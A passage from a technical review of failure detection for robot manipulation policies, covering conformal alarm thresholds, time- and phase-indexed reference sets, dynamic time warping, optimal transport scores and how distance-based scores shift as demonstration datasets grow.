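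Exchangeability fails when conditions change. A new object, different lighting or a retrained policy can raise the scores of successful rollouts above the old threshold. Longer rollouts can too, because the score has more chances to cross it. Xu and colleagues took thresholds set under familiar conditions and applied them under altered conditions. This worked well in simulation with the moved camera, but on the real robot some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout. Calibrating on successes from the altered conditions helped, but this requires collecting them for each new setting. *SAFE* calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, and its false-alarm rate exceeded α on three of five benchmarks.

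### A threshold that changes over time

Some stages of a task vary more than others even in successful rollouts. A constant threshold has to tolerate the most variable stage, so it may miss a failure elsewhere. A time-varying conformal band addresses this. Xu and colleagues construct it as follows:

1. Split the calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. At each timestep t, compute the mean score μ_t over group A.
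3. Measure the spread s_t in group A as the largest deviation from the mean at time t, leaving out the most extreme rollouts.
4. For each rollout j in group B, whose score at time t is x_t^(j), find its largest scaled deviation above the mean, D_j = max over t of (x_t^(j) − μ_t) / s_t. (Their appendix prints the subtraction the other way round, which would suit a lower limit.)
5. Set h to the 1 − α quantile of the values D_j, and use the threshold η_t = μ_t + h s_t.

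An invented example with h = 1.5 shows the effect.

| Stage | Mean score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Grasping | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Placing | 3 | 0.5 | 3.75 |

A constant threshold would need to be about 9 to accept normal grasps, so it would miss a score of 5 during placing that the band detects. Because each D_j is a maximum over the whole rollout, the guarantee still covers all timesteps together.

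The band requires rollouts to reach each stage of the task at roughly the same time. If the robot is still grasping when most calibration rollouts were placing, a score of 6, which is normal for grasping, exceeds the threshold of 3.75. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because their Drawer task takes longer when there are more cubes to put away. Splitting the data also leaves fewer rollouts in each group. If twenty are divided equally, group B gets ten, too few for a guarantee at the 5% level.

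A simpler approach sets the threshold at each timestep to the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores for that timestep. This doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate over a whole rollout stays within α, because every timestep is another chance for a false alarm. With 30 independent timesteps and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, 79% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one false alarm. Real scores are correlated across timesteps, so the actual figure would be lower.

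Römer and colleagues compared the options for their detector, which combines a learned novelty score with the entropy of sampled actions. Detection time is the share of the maximum rollout length that passes before the alarm, averaged over detected failures.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Constant conformal | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
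| Separate quantile at each timestep | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The separate quantiles detected the most failures, and detected them sooner, but also flagged over a third of the successful rollouts. Even the two conformal thresholds had false-positive rates above their 1% to 10% target. Possible reasons are that some tests changed the objects and starting positions, and that the same rollouts were used to fit and calibrate the novelty score. The band detected more failures than the constant threshold, with slightly more false alarms, so varying the threshold over time seems to help on these tasks.

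### One outlier among twenty rollouts

With 20 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest calibration value, so a single unusual successful rollout can determine it. If 5% of successful rollouts contain a moment with an unusually high score, 64% of calibration sets will include at least one such rollout.

AUCPR hardly reflects this danger. Suppose one success scores higher than all 45 failures, and every other success scores lower than all of them. The AUCPR is then 0.92, but if that one success is in the calibration set, the threshold is higher than every failure's score and recall is zero.

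Seligmann and colleagues calibrated the alarm threshold at the 5% level on 20 successful rollouts per task and tested on the rest. The table compares the AUCPR of their per-token Mahalanobis score with its recall and false-positive rate (FPR) at that threshold. It omits Cups because the paper lists identical threshold results for both policies there.

| Task | X-VLA: AUCPR | Recall | FPR | π0.5: AUCPR | Recall | FPR |
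|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

On Blocks, the score detected about 3 of 45 failures with X-VLA and 1 of 33 with π0.5. The AUCPR alone does not explain this low recall, since the entropy of sampled actions had an AUCPR of 0.82 but a recall of 0.39 on the same X-VLA rollouts. VLA-FAIL as a whole still reached a recall of 0.52 with X-VLA and 0.82 with π0.5, almost entirely because of its check on successive action chunks.

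Seligmann and colleagues attribute low recall in these tests to outliers in the small calibration sets. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed for Blocks, because they make the point about the results in general and do not show the calibration scores for that task. Some outliers may come from the mix of starting layouts. They drew the calibration rollouts at random from all successes, including those with unfamiliar layouts. Such a success could be far from the demonstrations and raise the threshold for every other rollout.

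The false-positive rates are also imprecise, because removing 20 successes left few for testing. X-VLA succeeded in only 21% of its Stack T rollouts, so its rate of 0.00 there was computed from about two successes.

More calibration rollouts would reduce the influence of outliers. At the 5% level, 39 rollouts are enough for the threshold to drop to the second largest value, and with 100, five outliers would be needed to set the threshold. The simulated tests on LIBERO-Plus used 100, but we can't tell whether this helped the Mahalanobis score because the columns of results are probably mislabelled. On some task groups, the paper lists a higher recall for that score alone than for VLA-FAIL, which is impossible because VLA-FAIL counts an alarm from either score.

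Accepting more false alarms also lowers the threshold. With 20 rollouts and α = 0.10, the threshold is the second largest value. Deleting a high-scoring calibration rollout by hand lowers it too, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds, because similar successful rollouts will occur in operation and trigger alarms.

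## References indexed by timestep or task phase

A time-varying threshold still measures every embedding against the same reference set. An indexed reference changes the set itself. During grasping, for example, the monitor compares the current embedding only with nominal embeddings from grasping. If R_i holds the reference embeddings with index i, and i(t) is the index at time t, the score is

s_t = d(e_t, R_i(t)).

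The index can be a timestep, counted from the start of the run, or a task phase. The distance d can be any of those described so far. (The token positions for which Seligmann and colleagues keep separate statistics are places within one action chunk, so they do not index the reference by time.)

### A normal embedding at the wrong time

Suppose a task has two phases of equal length and the embedding has a single feature. The feature has a mean of 0 in phase A and 10 in phase B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The pooled values have a mean of 5 and a variance of 26.

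| Embedding | Pooled Gaussian, D² | Distance to nearest stored value | Current phase only, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 during phase A (normal) | 0.96 | About 0 | 0 |
| 10 during phase A (robot skipped ahead) | 0.96 | About 0 | 100 |
| 0 during phase B (robot is stuck) | 0.96 | About 0 | 100 |

Only the indexed score detects the two failures. A time-varying threshold on the pooled score can't help, because during phase A the normal embedding and the wrong one both score 0.96. The pooled score doesn't show which phase an embedding resembles.

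### The precedent in batch manufacturing

Chemical engineers faced this problem in the 1990s. In a batch process, such as making a polymer in a reactor, temperatures and pressures are supposed to change during the batch, so a reading that is normal in the last hour can indicate a fault in the first. Paul Nomikos and John MacGregor built a monitor from records of past successful batches. They subtracted each variable's average at each point in the batch and summarised the remaining deviations with principal component analysis.

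Their monitor tracks Hotelling's T², a squared Mahalanobis distance computed on the principal components, and the squared error that the components leave unexplained. The squared error has its own control limit at each point in batch time. The method needs batches that keep roughly the same schedule, and MacGregor later worked on aligning batches of different durations. Robot episodes usually vary in timing even more than batches do.

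### What a clock index costs

Suppose every demonstration in the example switches to phase B after step 10. A run that is 20% slower switches after step 12, so its embeddings at steps 11 and 12 each score about 100 although nothing is wrong. The delay grows in a longer task, and by step 100 the slow run is only where the demonstrations were at step 83.

If the demonstrations switch at different times, the reference for a single timestep can mix embeddings from before and after the switch. At a timestep by which 10% of them have switched, the reference values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, so an embedding of 10 scores 8.1 instead of 100. At a timestep by which half have switched, the fitted Gaussian is identical to the pooled one, so indexing by timestep doesn't help.

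Retries cause a more lasting mismatch. After a missed grasp, the robot has to reach again, so it lags behind the reference timesteps for the rest of the run.

Indexing also leaves fewer samples for each reference. A hundred demonstrations of 200 steps give 20,000 embeddings, but only 100 per timestep. With 1,024 features, the covariance at each timestep has a rank of at most 99, so it has no inverse. Four phases of equal length would have 5,000 embeddings each, although many of those are near-duplicates. If demonstrations vary in length, the last timesteps have even fewer samples, because only the slowest demonstrations reach them.

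The simplest remedy is a window. The monitor compares the embedding with the references for all timesteps within w steps of the current one and keeps the smallest distance:

s_t = min over u from t − w to t + w of d(e_t, R_u).

A window of 20 steps would accommodate the slow run up to step 100. However, the monitor would then also accept a phase B embedding up to 20 steps early, and it would take 20 steps longer to detect a robot stuck at the end of phase A. With a clock index, tolerating slower runs always means detecting stalls later.

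### Indexing by phase

A phase index doesn't depend on elapsed time if something else marks the phase boundaries, such as the natural checkpoints in some procedures. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Reliable Robotic Implantation of Flexible Microelectrode Array* (2025) describes a monitor that collects normal images at each checkpoint and fits a Gaussian to the features at each sampled image location. Its score is the largest Mahalanobis distance over all locations. This is a simple phase-indexed Mahalanobis score, though the features come from image patches rather than a policy.

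Other tasks must first be divided into phases. Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, taught a robot to grasp a box with a gripper that locks onto it. In the middle phases, the robot must press against the box without pushing in a locking pin. In the last phase, it must push in the same pin while rotating the gripper upright. A reference pooled across phases would treat pushing the pin as normal throughout, even though it is an error in the middle phases.

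Their algorithm infers the phases, which they call skills, from unlabelled demonstrations. It groups moments in which the operator seems to be heading for the same subgoal and the measurements are similar, and it processes all demonstrations together to keep the divisions consistent. Each skill gets its own Gaussian. The robot moves on to the next skill when it reaches the current subgoal, however long that takes.

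The robot keeps track of which skill it is executing, so the index adds information that the current measurement lacks. Willibald and Lee report that both their segmentation and their anomaly detection outperformed earlier methods on force-based tasks with two robotic systems. However, they use only a few signals, each with a physical meaning (poses, forces and distances to objects), so a handful of demonstrations may be enough to fit a Gaussian. These results may not carry over to a policy embedding with a thousand features.

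A monitor that indexes references by phase but doesn't track elapsed time can also miss a stalled robot. If the robot stops moving halfway through a reach, it stays in the reaching phase, and its embedding remains normal for that phase. The monitor needs a separate limit on how long a phase may last.

Engineers who define the phases by hand have to do so for every task. *ValueFormer* (2026), which estimates a policy's progress from stage labels, has this limitation, although its estimator is small and trains in three minutes.

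### FIDeL: matching to the closest stored timestep

A monitor can also use the current observation to select the timestep. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret present such a monitor, FIDeL, in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. Its features come from a separate image network, either a ResNet-18 or DINOv2 (a general-purpose vision model), not the policy.

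FIDeL divides each camera image into patches. For every timestep and patch, it stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the nominal demonstrations. It ignores correlations between features, which removes the need to invert a covariance matrix and makes it possible to use a few dozen demonstrations at most. When a new image arrives, FIDeL works as follows:

1. For each stored timestep t, measure the distance from every patch of the new image to every stored patch, dividing each feature by its standard deviation.
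2. Find the cheapest way to pair up the two sets of patches. This is an optimal transport problem: each patch holds an equal share of mass, and the solution moves all the mass from one set to the other at the lowest total cost, W_t. A patch can be split among several partners.
3. Take the smallest W_t over all stored timesteps as the score, and record the timestep t_min at which it occurs.
4. Compare each patch's score with the conformal threshold for that patch at t_min, and raise an alarm if enough patches exceed theirs.

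Reading the threshold at t_min solves the timing problem of conformal bands, because a robot that grasps late still gets the threshold for grasping.

But the score itself is no longer indexed, because step 3 takes the minimum over a window as wide as the whole task. In the two-phase example, an embedding of 10 during phase A would match a timestep from phase B and score about 0, just as it does with nearest neighbours. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of pressing buttons in a set sequence, where the correct press depends on the earlier ones. No index computed from the current observation alone can detect such an error.

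On a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, FIDeL's score had an AUROC of 0.71 for individual frames, compared with 0.65 for logpZO. On a soldering task that a learned policy carried out, the figures were 0.87 and 0.83. The two methods differ in many ways besides how they handle time, so the gains could come from comparing patches instead. In a separate comparison of thresholds on the soldering task, letting the threshold vary by patch as well as by time clearly improved accuracy. Rolland and colleagues attribute this improvement to soldering errors affecting only a small part of the image.

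A threshold can also depend on the robot's state rather than the timestep. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) finds the stored observations most similar to the current one and measures how much the actions taken there differ from each other. The threshold is tighter where those actions agree, as in fine placement, than where they vary, as in free movement. The paper uses it to judge errors in a policy's actions when choosing between saved versions of the policy, so its value for alarms is untested.

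### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping allows for differences in speed but keeps the order of events. It aligns a run e_1, e_2, … with a reference run b_1, …, b_M, and either sequence may wait while the other advances. Let c(i, j) be the distance between e_i and b_j. The cost of the best alignment between the first i steps of the run and the first j steps of the reference is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }.

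Each move in the alignment advances the run, the reference or both. No move goes backwards, so a step from the run's phase B can't match the reference's phase B until the alignment has passed through all of phase A.

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) derives two scores from this table of costs. The on-track score aligns the run so far with the opening part of the reference that fits it best. The completion score aligns the entire reference with the opening part of the run that fits it best, so it stays high until the whole sequence has appeared. Both scores divide the cost by the combined length of the two aligned parts. The table below omits this division and uses the reference 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10.

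| Run | Embeddings | Fixed timestep | On-track | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed grasp, then a retry | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Stuck in phase A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Skips phase A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The fixed index gives the slow run, the retry and the skipped phase the same total. Warping ranks them sensibly, but the on-track score can't distinguish a stuck robot from one that is legitimately waiting. The completion score detects the stuck robot once successful runs would have finished the sequence, so its threshold still depends on elapsed time.

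Darwish and colleagues apply this to attention instead of embeddings. At each moment, they measure how much of the policy's visual attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on the strongest competing object, on the other objects and on the gripper. They align the sequence of these four numbers with a reference sequence from one successful run of the same task. The monitor stops the robot if either score stays above its time-varying limit for three seconds.

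They tested the monitor in simulation on four VLAs with reworded instructions, and also replaced the warping with a fixed time index:

| Policy | Failed runs | Stopped with time warping | With a fixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67 | 87% | 69% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 | 87% | 73% |
| UniVLA | 25 | 96% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 11 | 100% | 100% |

Both versions stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. This is good evidence that alignment matters, at least for OpenVLA and UniVLA. For OpenVLA-OFT, the two versions differ by only two failures. Both scores were also necessary. On OpenVLA, the on-track score alone stopped 63% of the failures, and the completion score alone stopped 72%.

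In these simulations, every run of a task started from the same layout. Runs on a real robot would probably vary more in timing, which should make a fixed index do worse. Warping is still somewhat sensitive to timing, and some false stops occurred when attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the reference. In most of the missed failures, the policy attended to the right object but physically missed it, which is a limit of the attention signal, not the alignment.

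A Mahalanobis distance on the same four numbers, scored one step at a time, stopped only 44% to 57% of failures.

### Optimal transport over a whole run

Few studies have directly tested indexing on a policy's own embeddings. *Rewind-IL* (2026), for example, includes Mahalanobis and clustering scores as baselines, but with a single constant threshold. The closest test is in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a system in which several robots work in parallel and call a human operator when a detector named FLOAT raises an alarm.

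Like FIDeL, FLOAT uses optimal transport, but it matches timesteps instead of patches. It spreads mass evenly across the steps of the current run and does the same for each demonstration. The cost of moving mass between two steps depends on the angle between their policy embeddings. FLOAT computes the minimum transport cost to each demonstration and uses the smallest of these as its score.

This score is sensitive to how long each phase lasts. Suppose a demonstration spends half its steps at 0 and half at 10, and the score is the mass moved times the ordinary distance it moves. A completed run that spends 80% of its steps at 0 scores 3, because 30% of its mass has to move a distance of 10. A run that splits its steps equally but goes through the phases in the wrong order scores 0, because the transport problem doesn't constrain order. Dynamic time warping penalises the wrong order but not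 the longer phase.

Yu and colleagues' formula, as written, also compares an unfinished run with whole demonstrations. Early in a normal run, part of the cost therefore comes from phases the robot hasn't reached yet, and the alarm threshold has to be set high enough to allow for this.

FLOAT was compared with the average cosine distance to the 50 nearest demonstration embeddings. Both used embeddings from the same policy, which had learned each task from 50 demonstrations.

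| Task and score | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang a mug: FLOAT | 78% | 18% | 80% |
| Hang a mug: kNN | 71% | 68% | 52% |
| Pour marbles: FLOAT | 98% | 9% | 95% |
| Pour marbles: kNN | 87% | 57% | 65% |

FLOAT and the nearest-neighbour score differ mainly in false alarms. Yu and colleagues attribute this to nearest neighbours reacting to a single unfamiliar step, while FLOAT responds to a sustained departure. This is plausible, but it suggests that FLOAT's advantage may come from averaging over time and have little to do with alignment. Averaging the nearest-neighbour score over a sliding window might have removed much of the difference. Isolating the effect of indexing would require comparing a pooled reference with an indexed one under the same embeddings, distance and smoothing, and none of the studies described here did that on policy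 embeddings.

FLOAT's errors match the arithmetic above. In one false alarm, the robot spent unusually long grasping the mug before hanging it successfully. FLOAT can also be slow to detect subtle failures early in a run. Matching took less time than the policy needed to produce its actions, even with over 1,000 demonstrations and tasks of about 100 seconds. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) reuses the score with a separate pretrained encoder to detect when a robot strays from expert behaviour during reinforcement learning.

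### Reading progress from the policy

A monitor could also learn to estimate how far the task has advanced. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear function of π0.5's internal activations to predict the share of the task remaining. On demonstrations, its predictions explained 95% of the variance.

The group's follow-up, *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), compares this estimate with the clock. If successful demonstrations last T steps on average and the function predicts a remaining share of p_t, the score is

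s_t = p_t − (1 − t/T).

If runs average 100 steps, a robot stuck since step 20 still has a predicted remaining share of 0.8 at step 60, when 0.4 would be normal, so its score is 0.4. But a successful run that proceeds evenly and takes 150 steps ends with a higher score of 0.5. Slow successes therefore require a higher threshold here as well. A robot that skips ahead gets a negative score and never triggers an alarm, because Bhardwaj and colleagues chose not to penalise fast execution. The score had an AUROC of 0.79 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones.

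Progress estimates can also be insensitive to the instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the same images, the original function's output hardly changed. Its output probably depended on the images alone, so a robot smoothly moving the wrong fruit would have appeared to be on schedule. Training on such mismatched instructions made the estimate respond to them, but the share of variance it explained on ordinary demonstrations fell to 33%.

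## How the scores change as the demonstration dataset grows

Adding demonstrations changes a distance score in three ways. If the new demonstrations repeat earlier behaviour, they only make the estimates behind the score more precise. If they show new layouts, routes or recoveries, they also widen the range of embeddings that counts as nominal. If an engineer retrains the policy on the larger dataset, the network maps the same images to different embeddings. These changes usually happen together, and only the first follows a simple formula.

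### Mahalanobis distances on fitted and new data

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a nominal embedding averages d when the mean μ and covariance Σ are exact. Now suppose an engineer estimates them from n independent Gaussian embeddings, and the monitor scores a new embedding e from the same Gaussian. The estimated mean has an error of its own, so the offset of e from it has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ. The inverse of the estimated covariance S is also too large on average:

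E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) Σ⁻¹, for n > d + 2.

*Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024), a paper on evaluating probabilistic forecasts, sets out the standard results behind this step, including the fact that the estimated mean and covariance are independent. Multiplying the two factors gives

E[D²] = d (n² − 1) / [n (n − d − 2)].

For the embeddings used in the fit, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is d(n − 1)/n, whatever their distribution. The table compares the two for d = 1,024.

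| Independent reference embeddings | Average D², fitted data | Average D², new nominal data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,023 | 15,222 |
| 2,000 | 1,023 | 2,103 |
| 5,000 | 1,024 | 1,288 |
| 20,000 | 1,024 | 1,079 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 | 1,035 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from error in the estimated covariance. With a sample of 2,000, the estimated variance is too small by chance in some of the 1,024 directions, and the distance divides by that variance. The problem doesn't show up in the fitted data because the covariance was estimated from that same data. These figures are for an unregularised fit, and regularisation reduces the gap.

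A threshold taken from the fitted data is therefore too low for new data. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the exact distribution of a closely related statistic, and the same argument works for a single new embedding. With 20,000 reference embeddings, the 95th percentile of the fitted distances is about 1,097, and about 35% of new nominal embeddings exceed it. With 2,000 reference embeddings, practically all new nominal embeddings exceed the corresponding limit. Factory quality control has long used separate limits for fitted and new data. JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), the manual of a statistics program, calls a chart of the fitted data Phase I and a chart of later data Phase II.

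A threshold set from held-out rollouts avoids this error, but it becomes too high as the reference set grows. Suppose a monitor with 2,000 reference embeddings has a threshold of 2,500, and a certain failure would score 2,000 if μ and Σ were exact. With the estimated values, it scores about 4,106 and triggers the alarm. After the reference set grows to 20,000, the same failure scores about 2,108, and the monitor misses it unless someone lowers the threshold.

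With a new threshold, the larger dataset makes failures easier to detect. Consider a subtle failure that adds 100 to the exact D². With 2,000 embeddings, it adds about 205 to the score, which is 1.5 times the nominal scores' standard deviation of about 133. With 20,000, it adds about 105, which is 2.2 times the standard deviation of 49. More data would barely increase this ratio, since its limit is also 2.2.

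### Why the frame count overstates n

In the formula, n is the number of independent embeddings, but consecutive frames of a demonstration are far from independent. In an extreme case, a logging program might save each of 2,000 independent embeddings five times. With n = 10,000, the formula predicts an average of 1,141 for new data, but the real average is still about 2,103 because the copies barely change the covariance.

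Real frames differ from one another, so extra frames add some information. However, some conditions, such as the lighting and the object's starting position, stay the same throughout a demonstration. For these, 50 demonstrations provide only 50 independent samples, however many frames each contains. A new demonstration therefore usually improves the estimate more than the same number of extra frames from an old one.

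The simplest way to measure the gap is to fit the Gaussian without some of the demonstrations and then score the ones left out. The held-out set has to consist of whole demonstrations. If it were a random selection of frames, the reference set would contain near-copies of each one, and the gap would seem much smaller than it is.

### Nearest-neighbour distances keep shrinking

Nearest-neighbour distances on nominal data also fall as the reference set grows, but they don't level off at a value like d. How fast they fall depends on the intrinsic dimension m, the number of independent ways the embeddings vary. If the embeddings varied only with an object's position on the table (two numbers), its orientation and the progress of the movement, m would be 4 even for an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

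The rate follows from the earlier density estimate, p(e) ≈ k / (n × volume of the ball). In m dimensions, a ball of radius r_k has volume V r_k^m, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so

r_k ≈ [k / (n p(e) V)]^(1/m).

For a fixed k, the distance is proportional to n^(−1/m). Ten times as much data multiplies the distance by 0.32 when m = 2, by 0.79 when m = 10 and by 0.95 when m = 50.

Object positions on a table, where m = 2, give a rough check of the formula. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of policies for a low-cost arm, measured how far ten test placements of a ball were from the nearest placement in the training data. The median distance was 25 mm with 12 training episodes and 5 mm with 200. For 200 episodes, the formula predicts 25 × (12/200)^(1/2), or about 6 mm. Embeddings may follow the formula less closely because camera noise sets a minimum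 distance between them, and a higher frame rate adds points along the stored paths without bringing those paths closer to a new rollout that runs between them.

An old threshold becomes too lenient here as well. Suppose m = 10 and 95% of nominal scores are below 10. After a tenfold increase in data, 95% are below 7.9. A failure well outside the nominal region keeps nearly the same distance, because the new demonstrations add nothing close to it. If it scores 9, it falls within the original 95% range but outside the new one, so the monitor can detect it with the larger dataset only if the threshold is lowered.

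The formula depends on the ratio k/n, so raising k in proportion to n keeps nominal distances constant. The threshold then stays valid for the same policy and behaviour, but the score still covers as wide a neighbourhood as before, so it doesn't benefit from the finer coverage.

### Dividing by distances within the reference set

Another way to compare scores across dataset sizes is to divide them by a typical distance within the reference set. The monitor computes the distance from each stored embedding to its nearest neighbours among the others, then divides new scores by the median of these leave-one-out distances. A value of 2 means the new embedding is twice as far from the reference set as a typical stored embedding is from its neighbours. If both distances shrink as n^(−1/m), their ratio stays the same.

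Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, computed both quantities this requires. FreeSpeed changes how fast a trained policy moves the robot. To speed up, it skips some predicted actions and enlarges the rest, but by less where the direction of movement changes. Hu and colleagues used distances to see whether this leads the policy into unfamiliar observations.

The example is a simulated task in which the robot moves a bowl to a tray. The reference set has 6,176 vectors from 50 demonstrations, and each vector joins the features of eight consecutive observations into 3,072 numbers. The score is the average Euclidean distance to the five nearest vectors. The table includes two simpler ways of doubling the speed. Both skip every second action, but one doubles each action it keeps and the other adds the skipped action to it.

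| Data scored | Task success | Median distance | Divided by training-set median | Divided by normal-speed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, leave-one-out | – | 2.121 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Rollouts at normal speed | 100% | 3.290 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Double speed, FreeSpeed | 100% | 3.569 | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| Double speed, actions doubled | 60% | 5.532 | 2.61 | 1.68 |
| Double speed, actions added | 42% | 5.886 | 2.78 | 1.79 |

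The last column gives the ratios Hu and colleagues report, which compare each method with the policy's own rollouts at normal speed. The column before it divides by the leave-one-out median instead. Larger distances went with lower success on this task, but four conditions provide only modest evidence.

The leave-one-out median is probably too low a baseline. Successive vectors share seven of their eight observations, so a training vector's nearest neighbours will often come from the same demonstration. A new rollout has no such neighbours. Part of the increase from 1.00 to 1.55 may therefore reflect this overlap rather than a change in the policy's behaviour. Leaving out the whole demonstration would remove the overlap.

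Even then, the ratio can change with the amount of data if the policy drifts from its demonstrations. Suppose every successful rollout drifts 3 units from the demonstrations, at right angles to the directions in which the demonstrations vary. If the typical spacing is 2.1, a rollout's distance is √(2.1² + 3²), or 3.7, which gives a ratio of 1.7. If more data halve the spacing, the distance falls only to 3.2 and the ratio rises to 3.0. A fixed threshold on the ratio would then produce more false alarms, while a fixed threshold on the raw distance would produce fewer.

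### Reference-set size and k in RoboART

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how a nearest-neighbour score depends on the size of the reference set and on k, the number of neighbours used. Their system, RoboART, estimates how well a policy will work under changed conditions without running the robot in them. An image generator edits ordinary camera images, for example to add a person beside the table or turn the lighting blue. RoboART then computes the average cosine distance from each edited image's policy embedding to its k nearest training embeddings.

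RoboART sets its threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags roughly equals the policy's usual failure rate, about 35%. It then predicts the success rate under a new condition as the share of edited images it doesn't flag. Because it uses only the first image of each episode, it predicts average success under a condition and doesn't detect failures within a run.

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on two diffusion policies trained on over 3,000 demonstrations of grasping. The hybrid policy, which leaves large movements to a motion planner, has an embedding of 512 numbers, while the plain diffusion policy has an embedding of 515 × 513, or about 264,000. The researchers compared RoboART's predictions with more than 20 real trials for each of twelve changed conditions. RoboART correctly predicted the surprising result that a change in table height hurt the hybrid policy far more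 than a person standing nearby did. The height change cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%.

The next two tables give the rank correlation between predicted and actual success, followed by the average error of the predicted success rate. For the hybrid policy:

| Reference embeddings | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.72 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 / 0.12 | 0.79 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.13 |
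| 1,000 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.69 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.72 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.18 | 0.49 / 0.23 |

For the plain diffusion policy:

| Reference embeddings | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.59 / 0.22 | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.20 |
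| 1,000 | 0.63 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.19 | 0.59 / 0.20 | – | – |
| 500 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.19 | 0.71 / 0.19 | – | – | – |
| 200 | 0.61 / 0.19 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.19 | – | – | – |

RoboART sets its threshold using held-out images scored against the same reference set, so an outdated threshold doesn't explain these differences. For the hybrid policy, the size of the reference set matters a lot with k = 10 but hardly at all with k = 1. Ten neighbours are 0.3% of a set of 3,000 but 5% of a set of 200, where the tenth neighbour can show a quite different scene.

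The plain diffusion policy showed the opposite pattern, with lower correlations for larger reference sets at k = 10. At four of the five sizes, the best correlation came from a k between 2% and 5% of the reference set. A k of 250 out of 2,000 was too large and lowered the correlation to 0.17. Majumdar and colleagues link the better results with small sets or large k to the policy's much larger embedding, but they don't test this.

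With only twelve conditions and about 20 trials in each, many of these differences could be due to chance. The plain policy's average error stays between 0.19 and 0.22 in every cell shown. A cautious conclusion is that a k chosen for one reference set may not suit a larger one.

The calibration was also unreliable for the plain policy. In a separate test, the conformal threshold flagged most of the real images from the changed conditions. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that 70 calibration images were too few for such a large embedding. They raised the threshold by assuming a usual success rate of 80% instead of 65%.

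*Beyond End-Task Success* (2026), a study of how robots retrieve past experience by visual similarity, also found that conclusions changed with the number of stored recordings. Retrieval with the policy's own encoder gave a negative result with 3 recordings, positive results with 10, and a negative result with 50. The quality of the recordings changed along with their number, so these results are not evidence of a trend, but they are a reason to test at more than one size.

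### Subsampling and approximate search

A growing reference set makes nearest-neighbour search slower, so engineers may store only a sample of it or use a faster, approximate search. Storing a tenth of the embeddings while keeping k the same multiplies nominal distances by 10^(1/m), or 1.26 for m = 10. A new threshold corrects for this average increase.

It doesn't correct for moments that the sample leaves out. If 100 of the stored frames show the gripper closing, a random 1% sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them. RoboART's results can't show the effect of these omissions, because its reference set contains only the first frame of each episode. Choosing frames that lie far apart would keep rare moments, but also every fumble and faulty image.

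Approximate search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours, so its distances can be too large but never too small. If it returns the tenth-nearest embedding instead of the nearest, the distance is typically about 1.26 times the true nearest distance for m = 10. Using the same search during calibration accounts for the usual error. Occasional large errors are more harmful, because one high score can raise the threshold when there are few calibration rollouts.

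### Retraining moves the embeddings

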